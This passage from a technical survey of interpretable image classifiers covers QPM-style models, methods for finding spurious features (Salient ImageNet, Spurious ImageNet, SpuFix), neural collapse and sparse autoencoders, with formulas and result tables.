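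The model made a different error in photographs that showed little besides the head, where it confused Rottweilers with black and tan coonhounds. The coonhound's set contains both head features, a neck feature shared with pandas and bears, and two of the four features that the Rottweiler and Doberman share. When the body is out of view, the Rottweiler score loses the contribution of features outside the coonhound's set, while any response from the Doberman-head feature raises only the coonhound and Doberman scores.

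Overall, it classified 87% of the images of the two breeds correctly. The failures are selected examples, so they don't show how many of the remaining errors the explanation would have predicted.

### More comparable classes and sets of answers

Such comparisons are possible only when two classes differ in a single feature, which is rare in QPM. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) makes them more common by adding a constraint. It finds the pairs of classes whose correlations with the features are most alike and requires the two classes in each pair to share four of their five features. For 200 species, it chooses 100 pairs, so each species is in one pair on average. The solver may later replace one pair with another if that improves the objective, as long as there are still at least 100.

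These near-identical sets create a problem in training. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of $p$ and its lookalike $q$, and the remaining probability $r$ goes to classes that use none of their features. The gradients of the usual classification loss are then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_{\text{shared}}} = p + q - 1 = -r, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_{\text{own}}} = p - 1 = -(q + r)$$

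If $q$ is 40% and $r$ is 0.01%, the push on the correct class's own feature is about 4,000 times as strong as the push on a shared one. Training would therefore push a feature that distinguishes a species by its red eye to respond to anything else about that species too.

CHiQPM counters this with a feature grounding loss, which rewards activity in all the features of the correct class, $S_c$, and penalises activity in the others:

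$$L_{\text{feat}} = -\frac{1}{\max_j f_j}\left(\frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{j \in S_c} f_j - \frac{1}{|\bar{S}_c|}\sum_{j \notin S_c} f_j\right)$$

On bird images, adding this loss left accuracy at 85.3% and reduced the share of features active in a typical test image from 39.9% to 22.3%. The features matched human descriptions of the birds more closely. CHiQPM also applies a ReLU after standardising the features, so an absent pattern now contributes zero.

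| Model | CUB-200-2011 | Stanford Cars | ImageNet | Structural grounding, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPM | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% | 47.9% |
| CHiQPM | 85.3% | 91.9% | 75.3% | 75.0% |

Norrenbrock and colleagues didn't use the pair constraint on ImageNet, because enough similar pairs emerged among the 1,000 classes without it, so it can't explain the gain there. They also fine-tuned CHiQPM for 70 epochs, compared with 40 for QPM, which may account for part of the improvement. Structural grounding rises partly because the constraint forces similar classes to share features. But the network's own correlations determine the pairs, so the result does show that those correlations tend to match human judgements.

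CHiQPM can also give a set of possible answers when the evidence is weak. For each image, it orders every class's features from most to least active. It can then return all the classes whose leading features are the same as those of the predicted class. Requiring more features to match makes the set smaller but increases the risk of missing the correct class, as these results for birds show:

| Leading features that must match | Average classes in the set | Sets containing the correct class |
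|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.17 | 96.5% |
| 2 | 4.43 | 93.8% |
| 3 | 2.12 | 91.6% |
| 4 | 1.45 | 89.5% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 85.3% |

One test photograph shows a bronzed cowbird whose red eye is pale and hard to see. A small CHiQPM, with three features per class, detected two features that several black birds share, but its red-eye feature barely responded. The model returned a set of black bird species that included the correct one. Its explanation shows which features it detected and which feature would have narrowed the set further.

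A technique called conformal prediction adds a guarantee about how often the sets contain the correct class. The researcher chooses an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, such as 10%, and sets aside some labelled images. For each one, the model calculates how poorly the correct class fits the image. A cut-off chosen to admit the correct class for a share $1-\alpha$ of these images then determines which classes to include for a new image. If new images resemble the ones set aside, the sets satisfy

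$$P(\text{correct class is in the set}) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

CHiQPM first excludes classes that don't share a minimum number of leading features with the predicted class. It then ranks the rest by the activation of any further leading features they share with the predicted class, plus the activation of the next feature in each class's own order.

Using this hierarchy makes the sets larger. At 90% coverage on birds, CHiQPM's sets averaged 1.73 classes, compared with 1.32 for a standard conformal method applied to the same model. At 95%, the averages were 9.05 and 2.41. CHiQPM's average rises sharply because sets that match on two features contain the correct class only 93.8% of the time, as the table above shows, so reaching 95% requires including classes that match on just one.

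The guarantee also holds only on average, so coverage could be well below 95% for a difficult species if it is higher for the others. The guarantee no longer holds if the model is applied to photographs unlike those used to set the cut-off.

### Using the frozen features of a foundation model

*DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) applied the method to DINOv2, a vision foundation model that learned general-purpose features from a large collection of unlabeled images. DINOv2 is a transformer that divides an image into patches and produces a list of numbers for each patch and a separate summary of the whole image.

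DINO-QPM leaves DINOv2 unchanged. A small trainable network converts each patch's 768 numbers into 512 features, and averaging over the patches gives one value per feature, as global average pooling does in a ResNet. QPM's procedure then selects 50 features and assigns five to each class. Two extra penalties on activity in the feature values and their maps reduce scattered responses to the background.

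| Model | CUB-200-2011, uncropped | Stanford Cars | Activation on the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on DINOv2's image summary | 87.9% | 91.7% | 42.6% |
| QPM with ResNet-50 | 82.9% | 92.1% | 82.9% |
| DINO-QPM | 88.3% | 94.0% | 95.0% |

DINO-QPM was more accurate than an ordinary linear layer on the same frozen model, even though each class used only five features. A version with 40 features, four per class, was equally accurate. Training took about six seconds per epoch, compared with 40 for the ResNet-50 version, because DINOv2 has to process each image only once. Zimmermann and colleagues report no results for ImageNet, where many more classes would have to share each feature.

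The last column gives the share of the class's activation map that falls within the bird's outline, widened slightly to allow for the size of the patches. A high share is reassuring but doesn't prove that the map shows what a decision was based on. Zimmermann and colleagues also trained a version that classified images from DINOv2's summary and drew its maps from the patches. The patches played no part in its decisions, yet the share was 99.2%.

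Even in DINO-QPM, a patch can contain information from elsewhere in the image, because a transformer exchanges information between patches at every layer. Accuracy may depend on this. DINO-QPM's accuracy on birds fell to 86.5% with a larger version of DINOv2, in which the average patch had much less in common with the image summary. It was only 37.1% with the original DINO model, in which the two also had little in common. So when a feature map highlights a beak, the model stored the evidence there, but some of it may have come from other parts of the bird.

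### What the readable layer still hides

QPM's output layer for ImageNet contains 5,000 ones and zeros everywhere else, so a person can look up any class's features and compare them with another's. The rest of the ResNet-50, with more than 23 million parameters, is as hard to interpret as before. In the model's explanation, a Rottweiler has an active "Rottweiler head" feature, but that name is a human interpretation of heat maps. The maps show that the feature responds around the head, but not whether it detects the shape of the muzzle, the position of the ears or the colour of the fur.

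A single name may not describe a shared feature across all classes. Norrenbrock and colleagues examined the feature that their bird model uses to tell bronzed cowbirds from shiny cowbirds. When they compared only those two species, the feature's activation was higher by almost four times its mean in images where annotators had marked a red eye. Across all 200 species, the link with red eyes largely disappeared, because the feature also responded to other patterns in less similar birds.

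A feature may have one meaning among similar classes and several across the whole dataset. Training would allow this, because one misplaced response does little harm to a class whose other four features are inactive. The evidence so far comes from a single feature. If the pattern is general, reading the feature as "red eye" could be correct when comparing cowbirds but wrong for a gull.

Polysemantic features are probably a bigger problem on ImageNet, where an average of 100 classes share each of the 50 features. Norrenbrock and colleagues found that CHiQPM's maps are less trustworthy on ImageNet, where much of one feature's activation repeatedly fell on the same patch of the image. *MonoQPM* (2026) builds on QPM by splitting its features into separate concepts.

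## Finding out what the selected features detect, and which are spurious

People have to name the features in any per-class set, using labels such as "Rottweiler head", because the output layer contains only numbers. They also have to judge whether the pattern each feature detects belongs to the object. For the class "hen", a core feature might respond to the comb and a spurious one to the farmyard.

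### Tools for reading a feature

The simplest method is to look at the images that activate a feature most. These images often have several things in common, so Singla and Feizi add a heat map of the feature's activations to each one. In one of their examples, the photographs showed ground, water and sky, and the heat map highlighted the ground. In another, it highlighted both a cougar and some wires.

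When it is unclear what a feature detects, as with the cougar, a program alters the photograph to make the feature more active. It calculates how each pixel affects the activation, changes all the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeats this 25 times. The altered photograph of the cougar showed that the feature responded to the wires.

Altering an image to raise a feature's activation works poorly on ordinary networks. Thousands of tiny pixel changes can raise the activation sharply without forming anything a person can see, so the result looks like noise. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, makes the network less sensitive to such changes, so the alterations have to form something visible to raise the activation. This training also makes the network less accurate. The two adversarially trained ResNet-50s that Neuhaus and colleagues examined classified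 about 57% and 58% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 81% for an ordinary one.

Singla and Feizi's annotators rarely needed the altered images. When explaining their answers, they mentioned the "highlighted" regions over 1,200 times and the "amplified" ones only 29 times, though their instructions told them to use the altered images only when the heat maps were unclear. Wang and colleagues also look at the images of a class that activate a feature least. If the otter images that activate a feature most all show water and those that activate it least show otters on land, the feature probably responds to water.

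Vision-language models can suggest names automatically. Models such as CLIP represent images and phrases in the same space, so a program can search for the phrase that best fits a feature's top images. However, if those images all show hummingbirds at feeders, "hummingbird" and "feeder" both fit. A suggested name therefore still needs to be tested, especially since De Santis and colleagues found that random words sometimes supported predictions as well as real concepts did.

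### How well people can read single units

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether people can predict what activates a unit. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated it more. The study covered 767 units in nine networks and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

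People were right about 80% of the time when shown real photographs as examples, compared with 50% for guessing. Synthesised images helped less in every network where the researchers tried them. They worked better for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, but real photographs were still far more helpful. Larger networks and larger training sets brought no practical improvement in interpretability, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014.

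The 80% comes from an easy version of the test, in which the two new images were among the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues instead used two less extreme images, with the strongly activating one from around the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped sharply for both networks they tested. With synthesised examples it fell almost to chance. Some of the units that had been easiest to interpret became hard to interpret in this harder version.

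This matters for per-class sets because a feature also contributes to a class's score when it is only moderately active. But the top 1% of ImageNet contains as many images as ten classes, so a feature specific to one class could be nearly inactive at the 99th percentile. The harder test may therefore be unfair to such features. The units also came from many layers, so the results may not hold for the penultimate layer.

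Units were no easier to interpret when their activation was concentrated in one part of the image, or when they were active for few images. QPM's selection rewards sharply localised features. That may help people see where a feature responds, but these results give no reason to expect that it helps them understand what the feature detects.

In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that compares images. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity of a new image $q$ to a set of examples $E$, with plus signs for strongly activating images and minus signs for weakly activating ones. The program's estimated probability of choosing correctly is

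$$p = \sigma\Big(a\,\big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and $a$ is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. Averaged over 20 trials, this score had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy on individual units. Random variation in the human results limited the correlation to about 0.82. The score also correctly predicted which untested units people would find easiest and hardest. Applied to over 70 million units in 835 networks, it tended to be lower in more accurate networks.

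A program that only compares whole images can predict the human results almost as well as the data allow, so the test may mostly measure how similar a unit's top images look. A unit whose top images all show hummingbirds at feeders could score well even if nobody could tell whether it responds to the bird or the feeder.

### Core and spurious features in Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi asked annotators to make that distinction. They took the five features with the highest mean contribution to each of 232 ImageNet classes, giving 1,160 class-feature pairs. A network was unusually accurate or inaccurate on most of these classes. For each pair, five online workers saw the five images that most activated the feature, among those the network had assigned to the class, with their heat maps and altered versions. The workers also saw the class's name, its definition and three typical photographs.

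The workers decided whether each feature focused on the main object, a separate object or the background. A feature counted as spurious if at least three workers chose either a separate object or the background. They labelled 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. Features ranked fourth and fifth were spurious more often than those ranked higher, so testing more features per class would probably have turned up more spurious ones.

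The wording of the question affected the workers' answers. Singla and Feizi initially defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing what the object is. Workers then labelled a dog's limbs spurious, because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable as a dog. The final question was whether the feature was part of the object.

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the labels to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with five features per class. Workers labelled 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs as spurious, and these were spread over 357 classes. For 15 classes, all five features were spurious.

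A label based on five images is useful only if the feature responds to the same thing in other images of the class. For each pair, other workers therefore compared heat maps from across the 260 most activating images, about a fifth of the class. A majority said the heat maps focused on the same pattern for 96.5% of core features but only 86.8% of spurious ones, so labels for spurious features are less reliable beyond the five images they were based on.

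### Testing the labels with noise

These heat maps also make it possible to test other networks, by adding noise to the part of the image where a feature is active. If $m$ is the heat map, with values from 0 to 1, and $z$ is random noise, the altered image is

$$x' = x + 0.25\,(z \odot m)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of images of drakes. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Across all the classes, however, noise on core and spurious regions did about equal damage to the four networks that Singla and Feizi compared.

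Singla and colleagues later found several faults in this test. It used different images for core and spurious regions, the two kinds of region could overlap, and the spurious heat maps were less reliable. Their revised version gives each image one core region, slightly enlarged to cover more of the object. They measure accuracy with noise added outside that region ($A_{\text{core}}$) and with noise added inside it ($A_{\text{spur}}$).

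A network that tolerates noise well would show little difference between the two, whatever it relied on. Singla and colleagues therefore divide the difference by the largest one possible for a network with the same average accuracy, $\bar{A}$:

$$\frac{A_{\text{core}} - A_{\text{spur}}}{2\min(\bar{A},\, 1-\bar{A})}$$

Across 42 networks, this score averaged 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers, which suggests that transformers rely more on context. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 had almost the same ordinary accuracy, but their accuracy differed by nine points when noise was added outside the core region.

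The heat maps can also guide training. Singla and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a penalty on sensitivity to pixels outside the core regions, and added noise to those pixels in some batches. Accuracy with noise outside the core regions rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, while ordinary accuracy stayed at about 75%. But the test used the same kind of noise as the training, so some of the gain may come from tolerance to noise rather than greater reliance on the object.

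### Splitting a class's contributions into components

Neuhaus and colleagues raised two objections to this work. First, a noise test doesn't show whether a spurious feature is harmful, by which they mean that the feature alone can make the network predict the class. Second, selecting features by mean contribution can miss rare ones, such as the bird feeder. They instead look for what varies within a class.

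They begin with the vector of all the features' contributions to class *c*, whose entries add up to the logit apart from the bias:

$$\psi_c(x) = \big(w_{c1}f_1,\ \dots,\ w_{c,2048}f_{2048}\big)$$

They compute this vector for every training image of the class and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The result is a set of directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Any image's difference from the class average $\bar\psi_c$ is a sum of steps along these directions:

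$$\psi_c(x) - \bar\psi_c = \sum_l \big\langle \psi_c(x) - \bar\psi_c,\ v_l \big\rangle\, v_l$$

The angle brackets give the length of each step. Adding up the entries of the vectors on both sides turns this into a formula for the logit:

$$z_c(x) = b_c + \sum_j \bar\psi_{cj} + \sum_l \alpha_l(x), \qquad \alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\big\langle \psi_c(x) - \bar\psi_c,\ v_l\big\rangle$$

The first two terms are the same for every image, and $\alpha_l(x)$ is the contribution of component *l*. The decomposition is exact, so the components account for the logit as fully as the original features do.

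Suppose a class has only two features, with average contributions of 2 and 1. The two components are $v_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $v_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$. In one image both features contribute 5, so the difference from the average is (3, 4).

| | Sum of the direction's entries | Step along the direction | Contribution, $\alpha_l$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 6.72 |
| Component 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.28 |
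| Total | | | 7.00 |

The components' average contributions add up to the same total as the two features' contributions. The second component adds little because its entries nearly cancel. A component can therefore vary a lot within a class and still hardly affect the score, so variance alone is not enough to choose which components to inspect.

Neuhaus and colleagues take the 128 components with the most variance in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each one, they start from a plain grey image and alter it within a fixed limit to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible. They keep the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigns to the class. Because the starting image is plain grey, anything recognisable in the result must come from the network. If the image for "hummingbird" shows a feeder but no bird, and the network still confidently predicts "hummingbird", the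 feeder is probably enough to trigger the prediction.

A machine-learning researcher then inspected the ten components for each class and marked a component as spurious if it met three criteria. The synthesised image had to show mainly something other than the class, the five most activating training images had to show the same thing, and the heat maps had to fall mostly outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and identified 337 components as spurious. A second person checked these and rejected 15, which left 322 components in 233 classes.

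### The hummingbird and the feeder

Neuhaus and colleagues applied their method to the "hummingbird" class, using Singla and Feizi's network. The five features with the highest mean contribution all had similar top images, and none revealed the bird feeder. The top five components separated different kinds of hummingbird photograph, including those with a feeder.

The difference comes from ranking by variance instead of by the mean. If a feeder feature contributes a value of 4 in 15% of the images and 0 in the rest, its variance is 0.15 × 0.85 × 16, or about 2. A feature that contributes 1 in every image has a higher mean but zero variance, so component analysis would find the feeder feature first.

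It also reduces duplication, because the components are at right angles to each other. For "badger", three of the top five features had the same five top images. Across all 1,000 classes, the top components shared images much less often than the top features did. But each component is a weighted mixture of all 2,048 contributions, so it no longer identifies a few specific features.

Singla and colleagues found 630 spurious features and Neuhaus and colleagues found 322, but the first group used a looser standard, counting any feature outside the object. Neuhaus and colleagues counted only those that could trigger a prediction. The two projects also used different networks and inspected different numbers of candidates, so the totals don't show which method finds more.

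### Real images without the object

To check that these features are harmful, Neuhaus and colleagues searched for photographs that show the spurious object without the class. They sorted the nine million photographs in the Open Images collection by $\alpha_l$ and looked through the top results. Four networks, three of them trained in the ordinary way, all labelled certain feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some of the feeders had bees on them, and the networks still labelled these as hummingbirds, even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

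Accuracy on the ImageNet test set can miss such errors, because the set may contain no feeders without hummingbirds. In other cases, two classes share the spurious object. For example, jets of water appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so networks mistake many fountains for fireboats.

The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. Two people confirmed that each photograph shows the spurious object but not the class, and a photograph was included only if at least two of the four networks misclassified it. Neuhaus and colleagues score a network by the chance that it gives the class a higher probability on a randomly chosen test image of the class than on a randomly chosen one of these photographs. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score 0.5.

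The adversarially trained ResNet-50 averaged 0.630, while an ordinary one averaged 0.851. For "bookshop", the adversarially trained model scored only 0.332, so it usually assigned a higher bookshop probability to a shop front than to a real bookshop. Training first on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet that has separate classes for flags and bird feeders, raised one transformer's score from 0.850 to 0.917.

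A network can score high and still make frequent errors, because the score depends only on how the probabilities are ordered. For "quill", a large ConvNeXt scored 0.93 but labelled over 70% of the pictures of handwriting as quills. The scores can also understate how well a network would do in everyday use, because the set contains only photographs that at least two networks had already misclassified. They don't measure how often a network would misclassify an ordinary picture of a feeder.

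### SpuFix

Once someone has marked a component as spurious, its contribution can simply be left out of the logit. SpuFix, the correction that Neuhaus and colleagues propose, subtracts only the positive part:

$$z'_c(x) = z_c(x) - \sum_{l \in \mathcal{S}_c} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}_c$ is the set of spurious components for the class. If component 1 in the example represented the feeder, the score before the bias would fall from 10 to 3.28. The method needs no retraining or new labels.

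It can also be applied to other networks. For each spurious component, a program looks for the direction in the new network's contributions that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ over the training images of the class:

$$u_l \propto \sum_{i} \big(\tilde\psi_c(x_i) - \bar{\tilde\psi}_c\big)\, \alpha_l(x_i)$$

The tilde marks the new network's contributions. SpuFix then accounts for any overlap between the directions for different components and removes the positive part along $u_l$.

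| Network | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Score on Spurious ImageNet, before | Score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ViT-B, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 85.9% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| EVA-Giant | 89.8% | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

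SpuFix closed 36% of the gap to a perfect score in the network where Neuhaus and colleagues found the components, but only 6% in the ordinary ResNet-50. Comparing shares of the gap allows for the stronger networks having less room to improve, so the matched directions probably capture only part of what those networks use. The small loss of accuracy in the first row comes partly from some test images of "puck" or "balance beam" in which cropping has removed the object, so only the surroundings could have led to the right answer.

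The evaluation is somewhat circular, because $\alpha_l$ determines both which photographs enter the dataset and what SpuFix removes. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore collected ten new photographs for each of three classes without using any network. The adversarially trained network wrongly predicted the class in 21 of the 30 photographs before SpuFix was applied and in 7 afterwards. This is encouraging, but it covers only three classes, and they didn't check the other networks this way. SpuFix also changes one class's logit at a time, so its effect depends on how the weights divide the evidence among classes, and different divisions can give the same predictions.

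Wang and colleagues instead retrain the output layer. They first rank each class's images by how active the class's spurious features are, measured in standard deviations from the class average. All 89 networks tested were less accurate on the lowest-ranked images than on the highest-ranked, typically by 10 to 30 points. For five networks, they then retrained the output layer on the 100 lowest-ranked training images from each of the 357 classes. This reduced the gap to below 5 points but lowered overall accuracy by one to three points. Retraining on random images did not close the gap. Because this method leaves the features unchanged, the networks must already have had usable evidence about the objects themselves.

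*Corner Cases* (2025) notes that less is known about how well such corrections work when the object's size or position changes.

### Where the labels and tests disagree

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the class. Singla and colleagues found a feature, apparently responding to mountains, that is spurious for "alpine ibex", "marmot" and "ski" but core for "mountain", "valley" and "volcano". In Wang and colleagues' data, 63.8% of spurious features were core for at least one other class. Disabling such a feature throughout the network would therefore damage some classes to correct others. It is safer to change the weight that connects the feature to the affected class.

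A spurious feature can also make networks less accurate on its own class. Photographs of car wheels usually show the car's body, which is spurious for the wheel class but a core feature for several kinds of car. Networks were on average 54 percentage points less accurate on the wheel photographs where the body was most prominent. The label was often the problem, since in the five classes where this effect was strongest, 80% of the images with the most prominent spurious features contained objects from more than one class.

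Annotators also disagree. Four of the top features for "groom" had nearly identical images and heat maps, yet annotators labeled three of them spurious and one core by majority vote, and three of those four votes were three to two. Neuhaus and colleagues avoid this by requiring two people to agree. Their second person saw only the components that the first had marked, so the rule removes doubtful findings but does not recover any that the first person missed.

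Networks trained on the same data tend to depend on context in the same classes. For a typical pair of the 89 networks, the correlation between their accuracy gaps across classes was 0.69. Wang and colleagues conclude that the data matter far more than the training method. The method still matters. On Spurious ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.851 and a ResNet-101 scored 0.748, though both were trained on ImageNet alone.

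Different tests can lead to opposite conclusions. In tests with noise, transformer-based versions of CLIP seemed especially dependent on context. On Wang and colleagues' natural images, CLIP did better on photographs without the usual context than its accuracy on photographs with it would suggest. The result with natural images is probably the better guide, because a photograph of an otter on land is closer to what a network will process in use than an otter surrounded by noise.

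### Newer uses of these datasets

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) uses the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet to test models that answer questions about images. A language model proposes objects that often appear with each class, and a detector ranks photographs by how clearly they show each object. This method needs no annotators and gives every cue a name from the start, but it can find only cues that the language model proposes and the detector recognises.

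An updated version of the study includes Qwen3.5, a model from 2026, which was asked whether an object was in a photograph. When the object was present, the model detected it in 97.0% of photographs with the strongest cue and 83.3% of those without it. When the object was absent, the model wrongly reported it in 18.8% of photographs with the cue and 1.9% of those without. For another model, LLaVA, the strongest false cue for "bird" was a feeder. Hosseini and colleagues chose the cue with the largest effect for each class, which exaggerates these differences somewhat, but the differences were still larger than a random baseline would produce.

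Warning the models about misleading cues made little difference. To test whether the language component was responsible, Hosseini and colleagues trained linear classifiers directly on the averaged output of an image encoder. The classifiers were still about six points less accurate when the usual context was missing, so at least part of the problem comes from the image features or from how a linear layer learns to weight them.

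## Using combinations of neurons instead of single neurons

A single neuron, meaning one number in the list that enters the output layer, may not be the right unit for explaining a class. Some neurons respond to several different patterns (they are "polysemantic"). For example, the feature that QPM used to spot a cowbird's red eye also responded to other patterns in less similar birds. A network can also spread one concept over many neurons. Several methods therefore look for combinations of neurons and try to explain each class with a few of these combinations.

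*MonoQPM* gives a clear example of a polysemantic feature. Norrenbrock and colleagues trained a QPM with 50 features on a mixture of 200 bird species and 196 car models, and birds and cars often shared features. For one such feature, the activity in earlier layers fell into two clusters, one for birds and one for cars. We couldn't tell which of the two patterns the network had found just by knowing that this feature contributed to a class's score.

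### Concepts spread over several filters

*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) provided early evidence using over 60,000 images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each concept, it trained a linear classifier on the average activations of all the filters in a layer of AlexNet. This classifier computes the same kind of weighted sum as a logit. The paper then compared it with a classifier that used only a single filter.

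In the last convolutional layer, the combination of filters was at least as accurate as the best single filter for 88.1% of concepts. Most of the exceptions were concepts with very few training images. Accuracy levelled off at about 15 filters for scenes and by 50 for most other categories, consistent with Agrawal and colleagues' results for object classes.

Fong and Vedaldi also found that concepts share filters. One filter in the last convolutional layer responded to sheep, horses and cows, and seemed to detect the torso of a grazing animal. Unlike the feature for birds and cars, this filter may have a single meaning even though several classes activate it. Counting the classes that activate a feature is therefore not enough to show that it is polysemantic.

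Looking only at a filter's top images can hide how poorly it does on others. When Fong and Vedaldi used the best single filter to outline dogs or aeroplanes, the outlines made sense only for the images on which it did best. Combinations of filters gave sensible outlines for most images.

The weights of a combination form a direction in feature space, and these directions partly reflect how concepts are related. The direction closest to "dog" was "cat". Subtracting "green" from "grass" and adding "blue" gave a direction closest to "sky", although the match was weak, with a cosine similarity of 0.17.

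These results show that a combination of filters contains more information about a concept than a single filter does. AlexNet may not use that combination, though, because Fong and Vedaldi trained the classifiers after the network itself had been trained. To find out what a network uses, we have to connect these combinations to its output weights.

### Neural collapse and the freedom to rotate

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, showed how the features and output weights line up at the end of training. They kept training networks that already classified almost every training image correctly. The same pattern, which they called neural collapse, developed in all three kinds of network and on all seven datasets they used, which had equal numbers of images per class.

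Let $\mu_c$ be the mean feature vector for class *c* and $\mu$ the mean over all classes. As training continues:

- The features of every training image approach the mean of its class.
- The centred means, $\mu_c - \mu$, approach equal lengths and equal angles. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two is $-1/(C-1)$, the widest separation possible for all pairs at once.
- The weights of each class become proportional to its centred mean, so $w_c \propto \mu_c - \mu$.
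- The network's prediction becomes the class whose mean is nearest to the image's features.

A feature's mean contribution to its class, measured relative to the average image, is $w_{cj}(\mu_{cj}-\mu_j)$. Under full collapse, this is proportional to $(\mu_{cj}-\mu_j)^2$, so ranking features by contribution, by the absolute size of the weight, or by the distance between the feature's mean activation for the class and its overall mean would give the same order.

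But neural collapse doesn't determine how many features share the total. Rotating all the features and all the weights together by the same rotation $R$ leaves every logit unchanged:

$$(Rw_c)\cdot(Rf) = w_c \cdot f$$

Papyan and colleagues' definition allows any such rotation. *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with $d=K$* (2024) describes the same freedom in a simplified model that treats the features as free variables. Here are two arrangements of four classes. Each number is a feature's mean activation relative to the average image, and the same numbers are the classes' weights.

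| Class | First arrangement, Features 1 to 4 | Second arrangement, Features 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87, −0.29, −0.29, −0.29 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0 |
| B | −0.29, 0.87, −0.29, −0.29 | 0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 0 |
| C | −0.29, −0.29, 0.87, −0.29 | −0.58, 0.58, −0.58, 0 |
| D | −0.29, −0.29, −0.29, 0.87 | −0.58, −0.58, 0.58, 0 |

In both arrangements, a typical image of A gets a score of 1 for A and −1/3 for each other class, apart from a shared constant. In the first arrangement, each feature belongs to one class, and Feature 1 supplies 75% of A's score. In the second, each of the first three features is high for two classes and supplies a third of A's score. Both networks show complete neural collapse, but only the first has class-specific features.

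A ReLU prevents negative features, which rules out many rotations. But the second arrangement is still possible, because adding 0.58 to each of the first three features makes every value non-negative without changing the centred means.

To get class-specific features, the means must be at right angles to one another before centring. Right angles alone aren't sufficient, because, as *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (2026) makes explicit in its definitions, a set of perpendicular means can also have any orientation. Combining right angles with non-negative values settles the matter. For two classes A and B,

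$$\mu_A\cdot\mu_B = \sum_j \mu_{Aj}\,\mu_{Bj} = 0$$

No term in this sum can be negative, so every term must be zero, and no feature can be active for both classes.

*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) proves that training leads to this arrangement in a two-layer ReLU network that starts with small weights. The proof requires images to be positively correlated within a class and negatively correlated between classes. Photographs of hens and ducks are unlikely to meet that condition at the pixel level, so the theorem shows that ReLU can favour class-specific features, but not that it does so in a ResNet-50.

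In the ResNet-50s that Norrenbrock and colleagues examined, a typical feature was active for many classes on birds and cars, but with the newer set of ImageNet weights, many features detected a single class.

### Rewriting activations with a sparse autoencoder

If the useful directions don't line up with single neurons, we have to search for them. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning a dictionary of directions and rewriting each feature vector as a sum of a few of them. Its encoder calculates how active each direction is:

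$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} f + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Its decoder adds up the directions $d_k$ in proportion to their activity. Training reduces the reconstruction error $e$ while keeping most activities at zero, either by penalising their size or by allowing only a fixed number to be active. The dictionary usually has more directions than the network has features, which is possible because the directions don't have to be at right angles. The larger dictionary allows for superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons.

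When the autoencoder reads the features that enter the output layer, each direction's contribution to a logit follows from the output weights:

$$f = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_k a_k d_k + e$$

$$z_c = b_c + w_c\cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_k a_k\,(w_c\cdot d_k) + w_c\cdot e$$

The contribution of direction *k* is $a_k(w_c\cdot d_k)$. As with single features, comparing these contributions between two classes is safest. If only averaging and a linear layer follow the final feature maps, an autoencoder trained on the cells of those maps works the same way, with $a_k$ averaged over the cells.

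The last term is the part of the logit that the dictionary doesn't explain. Even a small reconstruction error can matter if it lies in a direction the output layer is sensitive to. Suppose the features are (4.2, 2.9) and the autoencoder reconstructs them as (4, 3), using one direction, (0.8, 0.6), with an activity of 5.

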